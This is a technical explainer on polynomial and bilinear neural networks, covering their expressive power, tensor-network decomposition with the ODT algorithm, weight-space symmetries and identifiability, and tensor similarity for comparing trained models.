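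The new models' MLP is a bilinear layer with normalization after the product. Replacing it with an ordinary MLP lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, though this comparison may favor the bilinear layer, since the rest of the network was designed around products. Wang and colleagues also put the polynomial convolution and attention modules into a conventional model with its original training recipe, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. These modules also contain extra convolutions, which may explain some of the gain. Restoring softmax inside the new attention module lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, while replacing the whole module with standard attention lowered it by 1.3. The results are strong evidence that image recognition doesn't need elementwise nonlinearities, but much weaker evidence that products are better.

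Products are harder to train because multiplying two large values gives a larger one, and the effect compounds over layers. Wang and colleagues multiply each layer's contribution by a learned number between 0 and 1, which starts smaller in deeper layers. With a more standard scaling that started at 1, accuracy fell by 12.8 points. The models are narrow and deep, with up to nearly 200 layers, and run more slowly than the conventional models with the same number of operations.

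Most of these models still contain layer normalization, so they aren't polynomials of the image. Wang and colleagues also trained versions whose normalization uses fixed statistics after training, which leaves only additions and multiplications. The small convolutional version scored 82.7%, five points above the best earlier result of this kind. They wanted such a network for use with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read but handles only additions and multiplications efficiently.

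### What depth adds

A deep polynomial network can compute some functions with far fewer units than a shallow one. Suppose the input consists of 16 vectors of ten numbers each, and the task is to multiply eight dot products:

(x₁ᵀx₂)(x₃ᵀx₄)…(x₁₅ᵀx₁₆).

A network that works in stages needs 80 multiplications to compute the eight dot products and seven more to combine them. A shallow network instead outputs a weighted sum of hidden units, each of which multiplies 16 linear functions, one for each vector. Multiplying out the dot products gives 10⁸ terms, and the shallow network can compute each term with one hidden unit.

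No other choice of units would reduce the number needed. We can arrange the coefficients in a matrix, with a row for every choice of one entry from each odd-numbered vector and a column for every choice of one entry from each even-numbered vector. This matrix is an identity matrix with 10⁸ rows, so its rank is 10⁸. Each hidden unit contributes a matrix of rank one, so the network needs 100 million of them.

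Nadav Cohen, Or Sharir and Amnon Shashua proved in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) that such functions are typical of convolutional networks that combine neighboring positions step by step using only sums and products. For almost every setting of the weights, a shallow network needs exponentially many units to compute or even approximate the same function. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) state the underlying fact about tensors in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*. Almost every tree-structured tensor of order d, with r values passing along each internal link, has a CP rank of at least r^(d/2). For r = 10 and d = 16, this bound is the 10⁸ in the example.

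The theorem covers only shallow networks in which every hidden unit has one factor per position. It also concerns what networks can represent, and a function that a deep network can represent compactly may still be hard to learn.

### What width limits

A polynomial network of a given degree cannot necessarily represent every polynomial of that degree. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Joe Kileel, Matthew Trager and Joan Bruna, 2019) treats the set of polynomials that an architecture can compute as a geometric object and uses its dimension to measure expressive power. An architecture "fills" its space if this dimension equals the number of coefficients, in which case it can represent or closely approximate a sizable share of all polynomials of that form.

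A network with three inputs, two hidden layers of three squaring units each, one output and no biases has 21 weights. It computes polynomials of degree 4, which have 15 coefficients in three variables. However, its output is always a quadratic function of three squares, (w₁ᵀx)², (w₂ᵀx)² and (w₃ᵀx)². That function has six coefficients. The vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ add nine numbers, but three of these only set scales, which the six coefficients can absorb. The set of possible outputs therefore has dimension at most 12, so the network can compute almost none of the polynomials of degree 4. Widening the second hidden layer doesn't help, because the output is still a quadratic function of the same three squares.

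Kileel and colleagues proved bounds on the widths an architecture needs to fill its space. They also computed the dimension for many small networks and found that networks whose widths first increase and then decrease tend to be the most expressive.

A bilinear layer of realistic size cannot represent most quadratic maps between its inputs and outputs. Quadratic maps from 768 inputs to 768 outputs have about 227 million coefficients, and each hidden unit supplies at most 2,302 independent numbers, so covering all such maps would take at least 98,500 hidden units. Shazeer's layer had 2,048. This limits the layer to low CP rank, although a single interaction matrix can still have full rank because there are more hidden units than inputs.

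### Fixed degree and inputs far from the data

By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any accuracy, as long as the degree may grow. At a fixed degree, some simple functions stay out of reach. The best quadratic approximation to ReLU(x) between −1 and 1 is

x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16,

which is off by up to 0.0625. The error shrinks only about as fast as 0.14/N, so an error of 0.001 takes a degree of around 140. The crease at zero causes the trouble. Smooth functions are much easier, and polynomials represent products of inputs exactly, which a ReLU network can only approximate.

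Outside the region, the approximation quickly becomes inaccurate. At x = 10 the quadratic gives about 55 instead of 10, and at x = −10 it gives about 45 instead of 0. No non-constant polynomial can level off, and those of high degree grow extremely fast. In a chain of eight quadratic blocks, making the input 10% larger multiplies the terms of degree 256 by about 40 billion. In *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, the longer version of the Π-nets paper, Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020) warn that gradients can grow without bound for the same reason and call for more work on normalization.

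In practice, polynomial image models perform well on unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel. The small model with attention scored 39.6%, compared with 33.5% for its conventional counterpart. But unusual photographs still have pixel values in the normal range, and the models used layer normalization, which keeps hidden values from growing. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a strict polynomial would behave on inputs outside the range it was trained on.

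### Which designers wanted interpretability

Most of these designs were developed for purposes other than interpretability. Rendle wanted to make predictions from sparse data, and Π-nets were designed to be more expressive. The 2023 paper on regularization lists interpretability among the advantages of polynomial networks and leaves hybrids aside partly because they lose it, but its experiments measure only accuracy.

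Cheng and colleagues recovered an equation from a trained network. They simulated populations of prey (x) and predators (y), whose growth rates follow 1.56x − 1.12xy and −3.10y + 1.21xy, and trained a polynomial network on 100 points from the simulation. Multiplying out the weights gave 1.56x − 1.12001xy and −3.10y + 1.21001xy. This is a clear demonstration, but the true rule was a quadratic in two variables, and nobody can list the coefficients of their image models this way.

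Abhimanyu Dubey, Filip Radenovic and Dhruv Mahajan made interpretability the goal in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022). Their model is a single low-degree polynomial. Its quadratic part is a sum of terms λ(uᵀx)², the same form as a sum of eigenvector activations, and its cubic part is a sum of terms λ(uᵀx)³. The model matched ordinary neural networks on several real datasets, and people understood its explanations better in a user study. Its interpretability depends largely on the inputs. A reader can directly interpret a coefficient for a pair of inputs when each is a named quantity, such as a patient's age or the color of a bird's wing, but not when they are two pixels or two entries of a residual stream.

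*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduces the χ-net, a deep polynomial network designed for interpretability. The network is a stack of bilinear layers with biases, so with n layers its degree is at most 2ⁿ. On photographs of house numbers, a four-layer χ-net reached 86.5% accuracy and a comparable ReLU network reached 88.0%. Four layers allow a degree of 16, which gives far too many coefficients to write out, so the analysis has to work on the factors that generate them.

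## Stacked bilinear layers as tensor networks

Each bilinear layer can double the degree of its input, so a stack of n layers computes polynomials of degree up to 2ⁿ. Without biases, every term has exactly degree 2ⁿ. Appending a constant 1 to each layer's input lets the layer pass an entry on unchanged by multiplying it by 1, so the polynomials can also include lower-degree terms.

Take three layers of width 256, the size of the χ-net that Dooms and colleagues analyzed in most detail. The degree is 8, so each output corresponds to a tensor with eight input indices. Each index runs over 257 values (256 entries and the constant), which gives 257⁸ entries, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁹. At four bytes per entry, one output would fill 76 exabytes. Many of the entries are redundant because the order of factors in a product doesn't matter, but about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ distinct coefficients remain after merging. The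 three layers hold only about 395,000 weights, in two matrices of 256 by 257 each. (A χ-net has no separate D, because D can merge into the next layer's L and R.)

### Copying the input produces a tree

Tensor diagrams help keep track of so many indices. Each tensor is a box with one wire for each index. A vector has one wire, a matrix has two, and the tensor of a bilinear layer has three: two for the inputs and one for the output. Joining a wire from one box to a wire from another means contracting the two tensors over the shared index. The joined wire is called a bond, and its dimension is the number of values the shared index takes. The loose wires are the indices of the result.

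In a tensor network diagram of stacked bilinear layers, the second layer's two input wires must both carry the first layer's output, but a wire has only two ends. No box can copy the output, because every box stands for a linear operation and copying is not linear. Two copies of a vector h give the products hⱼhₖ, which quadruple when h doubles, whereas the output of a linear operation would only double.

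Dooms and colleagues solve this by drawing the first layer twice in a two-layer network. With three layers, the diagram has one box for the third layer, two for the second and four for the first, with eight copies of the input at the bottom. Boxes in the same row share weights, so storage grows only linearly with depth. The copies are used only for analysis, and the network still computes each layer once when it runs.

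The result is a tree tensor network, in which exactly one path connects any two boxes. The network is nonlinear only because its eight inputs are all the same vector. If they were different vectors, the output would be linear in each of them, so analysts can use linear algebra on the whole stack. Cutting any bond splits the tree into two separate parts, which the algorithms below depend on.

### The blow-up objection

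One objection to expanding a stack of layers into terms is that the number of terms grows very quickly with depth. Sharkey's expansion of a single layer, with the token's embedding and the attention output as inputs, had four terms. In a stack with residual connections, a layer whose input is a sum of m terms adds m² products to it. Starting from one term, there are 2 after one layer, 6 after two, 42 after three and more than ten trillion after six. Each term represents a kind of path through the network and is itself a large tensor.

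Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran into this problem in 2022. Ryan Greenblatt studied how small language models, with two to four layers, decide whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". He rewrote the models as sums of first-order terms, in which single words affect the prediction on their own, second-order terms for pairs of words, and so on. He never published the work, but he and Shlegeris describe it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. The method worked better on what Greenblatt calls "polynomial language models" than on the usual architecture. Even so, by the fifth order the expressions were so large that it was hard to reduce the computation to a practical amount.

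Greenblatt's other difficulty, largely unrelated to compute, was that the terms he could examine did not form a simple rule. He found many small heuristics, such as extra attention to capitalized words, and second-order terms that corrected the first-order ones. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

Riggs (2026) argues in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* for transformers built almost entirely from polynomial parts. When a reader brought up Redwood's experiments in the comments, Riggs agreed that expanding such a model term by term would fail for the same reason.

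### Norms and rankings without expansion

Many questions about a polynomial can be answered without listing its terms, such as how large its tensor is or how similar it is to another tensor. The norm measures size and is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The inner product measures similarity and is the sum of the products of matching entries.

For a stack of bilinear layers, both take a few matrix products per layer. Let G be the table of inner products between the tensors of a layer's outputs, so that the entry in row a and column b compares output a with output b. The table for the next layer is

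G′ = ½ D[(LGLᵀ) ⊙ (RGRᵀ) + (LGRᵀ) ⊙ (RGLᵀ)]Dᵀ,

where L, R and D belong to the next layer. With the identity matrix as G, this is the shortcut formula for the higher-order SVD of a single layer. The calculation starts there and works upward, and the diagonal of the last table adds up to the squared norm of the whole tensor. Biases require only an extra hidden unit that passes on the constant. Three layers of width 256 take about 400 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

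The calculation takes this little computation because the two subtrees below a layer share no wires, so a sum over all eight input indices splits into products of smaller sums. Similar tables can be used to rank the directions at any bond by how much they contribute to the norm. This answers the part of the objection about the amount of computation, at least for these quantities.

The tensor network doesn't make the polynomial's terms easy to find. Looking up one entry of the full tensor is simple, but with three layers, the coefficient of a product of eight different inputs, such as x₁x₂…x₈, is a sum over the 315 ways of arranging them in the tree. With four layers and 16 inputs, there are about 639 million ways. Searching for the largest coefficients would be even harder.

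The norm also depends on the tree, so two networks that compute the same polynomial can have different norms. A two-layer network can compute x₁²x₂² by squaring each input and multiplying the squares, or by multiplying the inputs and squaring the product. The first tensor has a norm of about 0.71 and the second a norm of 0.5. Averaging over all orders of the inputs would remove the difference. According to *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, this is intractable for deep networks because it destroys the tree, so the paper makes each layer's tensor symmetric separately.

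Efficient arithmetic doesn't help with Greenblatt's second difficulty either. If a model's behavior comes from hundreds of small heuristics, ranking them won't produce a short explanation.

### Trees of eigenvectors

The first attempt to decompose a stack was the method that Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used on their two-layer MNIST model. It works from the output down and uses each eigenvector of one layer as an output direction for the layer below. For two layers, the score for a class becomes

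Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼᵀx)²)²,

where λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the second layer, and wᵢⱼ and μᵢⱼ are the first-layer eigenvectors and eigenvalues that belong to it. Two first-layer eigenvectors interact only if they share the same i, that is, where their branches of the tree join. The eigenvalues indicate how much each branch matters, so an analyst could look for the most important subtrees.

The formula is exact, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. With three layers of width 256, each class has 16.8 million first-layer eigenvectors, about 40 times the number of weights in the layers. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expected the method to be useful for toy models and said it probably wouldn't scale without improvements.

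Going from the top down also ignores the scale of the lower layers' outputs. Suppose the first layer outputs a = 10x₁² and b = x₂², and the second layer computes 0.02a² + b². The second layer's eigenvalues are 0.02 for a and 1 for b, which suggests that a hardly matters. But the output is 2x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, so the term from a has the larger coefficient, because the second layer squares the first layer's factor of 10.

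Such rescaling is a special case of inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse at a bond, which never changes what the network computes, so the coordinates there are partly arbitrary. An algorithm that ranks directions has to choose coordinates that take both sides of the bond into account.

### The ODT algorithm

Dooms and colleagues do this with ODT (orthogonalization, diagonalization and truncation), an algorithm they adapted from the hierarchical SVD, an existing method for tree tensor networks. ODT finds one set of directions for each bond, which all copies of a layer share, instead of giving each branch its own eigenvectors. A bond of width 256 therefore never has more than 257 directions, however deep the network is.

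Orthogonalization starts at the input. The algorithm writes each layer's tensor as a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each pair of inputs. It factors this matrix into a small square matrix M and a matrix with orthonormal rows. The second factor becomes the layer's new tensor, and the algorithm multiplies M into both inputs of the next layer. In the example, M multiplies a by 10 and leaves b unchanged. The first layer now outputs x₁² and x₂², and the second layer has the coefficients 2 and 1 instead of 0.02 and 1.

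After this pass, every layer below a given bond preserves norms, so the part of the tree above the bond has the same norm as the whole tree. One can therefore rank directions at the bond using only that part.

Diagonalization starts at the output and works down toward the input. For each bond, the algorithm computes a Gram matrix, a table of inner products comparing what the rest of the network does with each pair of directions. It reuses the matrix from the bond above to avoid expanding the tree. The eigenvectors of the Gram matrix become the new coordinates, and its eigenvalues are squared singular values, which measure each direction's contribution to the squared norm. In the example, the eigenvalues are 4 for x₁² and 1 for x₂².

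Truncation then removes the directions with the smallest singular values from each bond and shrinks the neighboring tensors to match. The smaller network is a low-rank approximation of the original, and its error has a bound. A tree for n layers has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 bonds, counting copies. If the directions removed at each bond account for at most a fraction

ε² / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

of the squared norm, then the norm of the total error is at most ε times the norm of the original tensor. (The paper states the condition with the norm of the Gram matrix. Because the eigenvalues of that matrix are already squares, the bound holds only if one uses the singular values instead.)

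The running time is proportional to n·h⁴ for n layers of width h. For three layers of width 256, that is about 13 billion basic steps, a small computation for a modern computer. Memory is a tighter limit because ODT writes out each layer's tensor in full, with about h³ entries. This takes 67 megabytes per layer at width 256 and would take about 275 gigabytes at width 4,096, which is common in language models. The recursion for norms avoids this memory use by working with L, R and D directly.

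### A three-layer network for house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cropped from Google Street View photographs. Their network has a linear embedding, three bilinear layers of width 256 with biases, and a linear output for the ten digits. They trained it on grayscale images with added noise and strong weight decay. The normalization divided by an average that they could merge into the weights after training, so the final scores are exact polynomials of the pixels. The network classified about 85% of the test images correctly.

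Truncation removed about 70% of the bond dimensions with no loss of accuracy and about 90% with a small drop. The paper also reports an effective dimension for each bond, which estimates how many directions carry most of the weight. It compares against an ordinary SVD of each layer's tensor on its own.

| Bond | Ordinary SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
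| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output | 229.2 | 5.7 |

No layer has low rank on its own. The network's use of few directions is apparent only when the layers are analyzed together, which supports the case for a global method. Part of the difference between ODT and SVD is automatic, though, because scores for ten digits can depend on at most ten directions at the last bond. ODT therefore could not have found more than ten there, while an SVD of the third layer alone doesn't take the output into account.

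The effective dimensions also understate the network's complexity. The appended constant dominates the first two bonds, and leaving it out gives an effective dimension of about 14 for each layer. Dooms and colleagues suggest that this reflects the number of dimensions in which the images vary. But removing 90% of the dimensions, which leaves an average of about 26 per bond, already lowered accuracy slightly, so directions with small shares of the norm evidently still affect some decisions.

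The test loss dipped after truncation had removed about 90% of the dimensions, then rose steeply. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest, but did not test, that the network may have a core that generalizes and a long tail of spurious correlations, so that removing part of the tail upsets the balance and removing all of it helps.

#### The digit patterns

In the new coordinates, the embedding directions show localized edges and rough digit shapes, and the interaction matrices of the first two layers are sparse. Most of their large entries lie in the row and column for the constant. These entries make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers, and they only add directions, because they multiply each direction by 1. The third layer is denser, and most of the multiplication between directions happens there.

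Dooms and colleagues used this to draw pictures of what the third layer responds to. They computed the eigenvectors of its interaction matrix for each digit and traced them back to the pixels through the linear parts of the first two layers. The top positive eigenvector usually looks like a typical example of the digit, and the next one often shows its most distinctive stroke. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, as they were in the single-layer MNIST model, but they tend to show strokes that would turn the digit into a different one. For 5, they show a line that closes the top part, making the 5 look like a 9.

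In one example, the network classified an image of a 3 that looks much like a 9. The largest positive contribution came from a feature for the digit 9, but many small negative features lowered the score for 9, so the network chose 3 by a narrow margin. Someone looking only at the few strongest features would have predicted the wrong digit for this image. Greenblatt similarly found that many small effects mattered in language models.

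### Near-linear layers and the limits of the bound

The first two layers were almost linear, so the experiment hardly tested ODT on deep nonlinear computation. Although the network has degree 8, it adds directions in two layers and multiplies them in the third, which makes it close to a single bilinear layer with a better embedding. The accuracies on SVHN also suggest that the task requires little more than one layer of multiplication. A purely linear model reached only 23%, while a χ-net reached 83.8% with one layer and 85.4% with three.

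The digit pictures depend on the early layers not multiplying features. Otherwise, a direction entering the third layer would be a polynomial of degree up to 4 in the pixels, and no single image could represent it. ODT would still rank the directions, but interpreting them would require another method. A harder test would use a task that requires multiplication at every stage, such as computing the product of eight dot products, for which shallow networks need 100 million hidden units.

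The 90% figure compares only the sizes of coefficients, so with large enough inputs, the remaining 10% could contribute more to the output than the linear part. The successful tracing of digits suggests that this did not happen here, although Dooms and colleagues judged the pictures by eye.

The error bound is weaker than it may seem because it limits the error in the tensor, not in the loss. For an input x, including its constant entry, a degree-8 network's output can change by up to the norm of the error tensor times |x|⁸. If x has length 10, |x|⁸ is 100 million. Real errors will be far smaller, but the bound does not guarantee this. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

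The norm also doesn't depend on which inputs occur. In the example with the output 2x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, truncating to one direction keeps only 2x₁⁴. If real inputs are close to x = (0.5, 1), the true output is about 1.125 and the approximation gives about 0.125. The same problem affects the eigenvectors of a single layer, but higher powers make it worse. Dooms and colleagues describe adding the dataset to the decomposition as ongoing work. This would probably give better rankings, but the method would then depend on data.

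Depth also makes the bound's condition stricter. The bound guarantees an error of at most 10% of the tensor's norm if truncation discards no more than 0.067% of the squared norm at each bond of a three-layer network. For a 12-layer network, the limit is 0.00012%, because the number of bonds in the tree roughly doubles with each layer. The limit therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, even though the algorithm's running time does not grow exponentially. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so truncating more may still keep the error within 10%.

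### Residual connections and deeper models

Language models add each layer's output to a residual stream, whereas each layer of the SVHN network feeds directly into the next. A tree can in principle include these skip connections. Since xᵢ = 1 · xᵢ, a skip connection is an interaction between the input and the constant 1, so x + D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)) is still quadratic in the input with its constant. The layer's tensor then contains a large linear part by design, so finding that the layer is nearly linear would be less informative than it was for SVHN.

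*When Are Two Networks the Same?* points out that a residual stream carries the same basis through all layers, which largely determines the coordinates at each bond. ODT could still rotate each bond separately after absorbing the skip connections into the layers, but a feature that persists through the network would then have different coordinates at every depth.

*A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025), a tutorial for interpretability researchers, explains that diagonalization assumes that cutting a bond splits the network in two, as it does in a tree. In a network with loops, another path still connects the two sides, so the singular values no longer have the same exact meaning. The tutorial says the algorithm can still give meaningful results on such networks, but gives no error bound.

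No published work seems to apply ODT to a much deeper stack, or to one whose early layers are clearly nonlinear. *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, the later work that makes most use of the layer-by-layer calculation, compares whole networks instead of decomposing them. Most of its experiments use a single bilinear layer. The exception is a two-layer language model with polynomial attention and no MLPs. The paper states that it shows how to detect changes in a network more thoroughly than how to find the components responsible, and it proposes comparing individual paths through deep models as the next step.

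Few groups work on these questions. Tarasov and colleagues surveyed tensor methods for language models and found only a handful of very recent interpretability papers that analyze multilinear structure itself, rather than using tensor diagrams as notation.

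## When different weights compute the same function

Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the space of all settings as divided into classes, one for each function. Anyone who interprets weights needs to know these classes, because a pattern that appears in only some of the settings in a class can't be a fact about what the network computes. The classes matter even more when comparing two networks, or one network before and after further training.

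### Permuting, rescaling and swapping

Three kinds of weight change leave a bilinear layer's output unchanged. The first is to reorder the hidden units, applying the same order to the rows of L, the rows of R and the columns of D. The second is to multiply a unit's row of L by one nonzero number and its row of R by another, then divide its column of D by both. The third is to swap a unit's row of L with its row of R, since the order of the factors in a product doesn't matter.

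Here are two layers with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

| Layer | Unit | Row of L | Row of R | Weight in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | (1, −2) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| First | 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 3 |
| Second | 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Second | 2 | (10, −20) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 |

Both layers compute x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂². The second layer has the units in the opposite order, with the rows of one unit swapped and the weights of the other rescaled. But if we write each layer's ten weights as a vector, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is −0.12, so by this measure the layers look unrelated.

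SwiGLU allows fewer of these changes. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, shows that a nonlinearity on one factor rules out swapping the two factors, and that Swish also rules out rescaling L against R. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that rescaling R against D still leaves the function unchanged. Removing Swish makes a layer's coefficients readable, but it also allows more changes to the weights that preserve the function.

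Rescaling affects gradients as well as weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) reports that if a row of R is multiplied by c and the matching column of D is divided by c, the row's gradient is divided by c and the column's gradient is multiplied by c. A ranking of hidden units by the size of their weights or gradients in a single matrix therefore partly reflects arbitrary scales.

Fine-tuning doesn't normally permute hidden units, so subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones can show what fine-tuning changed. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) warns that permuting the units afterwards makes the difference large in every direction, which can hide the effects of fine-tuning. Someone could do this deliberately to conceal them. The interaction matrix Q doesn't have this problem, because all three kinds of change cancel out when one computes it.

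### Recovering the tensor from the function

The function of a bilinear layer completely determines its interaction matrices. If f(x) = xᵀQx and Q is symmetric, then

½[f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)] = xᵀQy.

This identity is called polarization. Setting x and y to standard basis vectors gives the entries of Q one at a time. In the example, f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = −2 and f(1, 1) = 4, so Q₁₂ = ½(4 − 1 + 2) = 2.5, which is half the coefficient of x₁x₂. Two layers that agree on every input therefore have the same interaction matrices, even if their L, R and D differ.

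The same holds at higher degrees. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* explains that every polynomial of degree n corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor of order n, once the input includes a constant 1 to represent the lower-degree terms.

### Are the hidden units unique?

Q for a single output does not determine the hidden units, but several outputs together provide more information. Borsoi and colleagues explain that a matrix can be factorized in infinitely many ways, but a CP decomposition of a tensor with three or more indices is usually unique, apart from the order and scaling of its terms.

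A bilinear layer is a CP decomposition of its tensor B, but this alone doesn't establish which weights compute the same function, because the function determines only the symmetrized version of B. In the symmetrized tensor, each hidden unit contributes the outer product of its column of D and the matrix ½(l rᵀ + r lᵀ), which generally has rank two instead of one.

*On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) studies sums of such terms. It restates an earlier theorem that guarantees uniqueness if no two columns of D are proportional and all the rows of L and R together are linearly independent. Each recovered matrix then gives l and r, up to scale and order. With 768 inputs, the theorem covers at most 384 hidden units. One of the paper's own theorems would allow as many hidden units as outputs, but it holds for almost all matrices, and symmetric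 matrices could be among the exceptions. Neither theorem covers a layer like Shazeer's, with 2,048 hidden units. For layers of that size, no proof supports reading individual rows of L and R as the layer's true parts.

### Uniqueness in deep networks

In 2025, Usevich and colleagues studied deep networks whose hidden units compute powers. They call such an architecture finitely identifiable if, for almost all weights, only finitely many other settings compute the same function, not counting permutations and rescalings. They proved that a deep network has this property if each pair of adjacent weight matrices has it when treated as a separate two-layer network. That two-layer network may use only as many inputs as the narrowest layer up to that point, so the condition gets stricter deeper in the network.

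If the layers never get wider from input to output and have at least two units each, squaring is enough to make the network identifiable. With a single output, the last hidden layer needs a power of at least 3, because rotating a pair of squared terms doesn't change their sum. *Polynomial-Time Power-Sum Decomposition of Polynomials* (2022) makes the same point for sums of two squared random quadratics. A layer of squaring units with d inputs also can't be identifiable if it has more than d(d + 1)/2 units.

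These results don't directly cover the networks that interpretability researchers train. They assume that L equals R, and they hold only for almost all weights. A transformer's weights may be among the exceptions because the map from one layer's hidden units to the next passes through the narrower residual stream, so its matrix has lower rank than a typical matrix of its size.

Even finite identifiability leaves room for different mechanisms. Usevich and colleagues give the example of a network with the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One version squares x₁ and x₂ in its first layer, then squares their sum and difference in its second. Another squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ first, combines the results into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, and squares those. The second output then comes from

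(x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² − x₂²)².

The whole network isn't unique, even though each pair of adjacent matrices is unique on its own. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such cases are rare. The example also shows why having the same function is different from having the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats having the same explanation as a separate problem.

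Residual connections can remove most of the freedom to change the weights without changing the function. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, proved that in a residual network of squaring units without biases, the function determines almost every setting of the weights, except for the signs of the rows. Their layers have no matrix D, so each unit adds its square directly to one coordinate of the stream, and reordering the units would change the output. A transformer's MLP has a D, so its units can be reordered or rescaled without changing the function, as long as D changes to match.

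Some recent work replaces power activations with general polynomials. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, settled identifiability for one hidden layer when the polynomial has sufficiently high degree, and settled part of the deep case. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) then proved that, in deep networks without biases, permuting units is almost always the only way to change the weights without changing the function. But at a width of 256, the proof needs polynomials of degree 653,060 or more, whereas bilinear layers have degree 2.

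### Tensor similarity

If only the function matters, one can compare networks by their symmetrized tensors and ignore the factors. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* does this with tensor similarity, a cosine similarity whose inner product between tensors equals the average product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs.

The case of two inputs and one output shows why the weights are enough to compute this average. Let

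f(x) = ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ + cx₂²,

g(x) = a′x₁² + 2b′x₁x₂ + c′x₂²,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of x₁² is then 1, the average of x₁⁴ is 3, and any product with an odd power averages to zero. Multiplying out f(x)g(x) and averaging each term gives

3aa′ + 3cc′ + ac′ + ca′ + 4bb′ = 2(aa′ + 2bb′ + cc′) + (a + c)(a′ + c′).

The first bracket on the right is the inner product of the two interaction matrices, and the last two are their traces. The same formula works for any number of inputs.

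The similarity is the average of fg divided by the square root of the average of f² times the average of g². For example, if f is x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂² and g is x₁² − 2x₂², which lacks the interaction, the average product is 11 and the average squares are 36 and 11, so the similarity is 11/√(36 · 11), or about 0.55. The two layers in the table, whose raw weights had a cosine of −0.12, have a tensor similarity of exactly 1. For layers with several outputs, one adds up the average products before dividing.

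For a single layer, the similarity is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. This isn't quite the right test of whether two classifiers are the same, because doubling all the scores changes a classifier's probabilities but not the similarity. Adding the same term to every score changes the similarity but leaves the probabilities as they were.

The measure symmetrizes deep stacks only layer by layer, so two stacks that compute the same function can have a similarity below 1, though a similarity of 1 still guarantees that their functions match. For example, one network might square x₁ and x₂ and then multiply the results, while another multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then squares the product. Both compute x₁²x₂², but their inner product is zero, so the measure would treat them as unrelated.

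### Tracking changes during training

The first experiment in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* used a classifier with one bilinear layer to recognize SVHN house-number digits. Training began with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit per stage until all ten were present. The next three stages kept all ten digits as a control, removed the 9, and then restored it. After the removal, the tensors for the digit 9 resembled those from before the model had seen a 9 and were nearly orthogonal to those from stages that included it. This pattern was much weaker in comparisons of outputs or raw weights.

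Most of this experiment follows a single training run, in which hidden units are unlikely to change places, so it hardly tests whether the measure works when they are permuted. The researchers did test this by training a second model from a different random start. The hidden units of separately trained models aren't aligned, so raw weights would be a poor basis for comparing them. The researchers took the difference between the second model's tensors before and after it learned the digit 9. The first model's similarity to this difference fell when they removed the 9 and recovered when they brought it back.

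The second experiment trained a bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on addition modulo 113. The model fitted its training examples almost immediately but jumped from chance to perfect accuracy on new ones much later, a delay known as grokking. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks: initialization, memorization and the final solution. They also showed that the model kept reorganizing after it reached perfect accuracy, and the frequencies of its cosine waves settled only near the end of training.

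The largest model was a language model with 2.9 million parameters and two attention layers that used products in place of softmax. It trained on about 3.9 billion tokens from the text dataset The Pile. Across 101 checkpoints, existing measures separated only the earliest from the rest, whereas tensor similarity showed several blocks of checkpoints with sharp transitions between them. This shows that the calculation works on a small transformer. It is weaker evidence that the blocks are meaningful, because nobody has matched them to particular abilities.

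### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Tensor similarity can be a very inaccurate measure of how two networks compare on real inputs, because real inputs are not independent Gaussian numbers. For example, the functions x₁² and x₁x₂ have a similarity of 0, but they are identical on data where x₁ always equals x₂.

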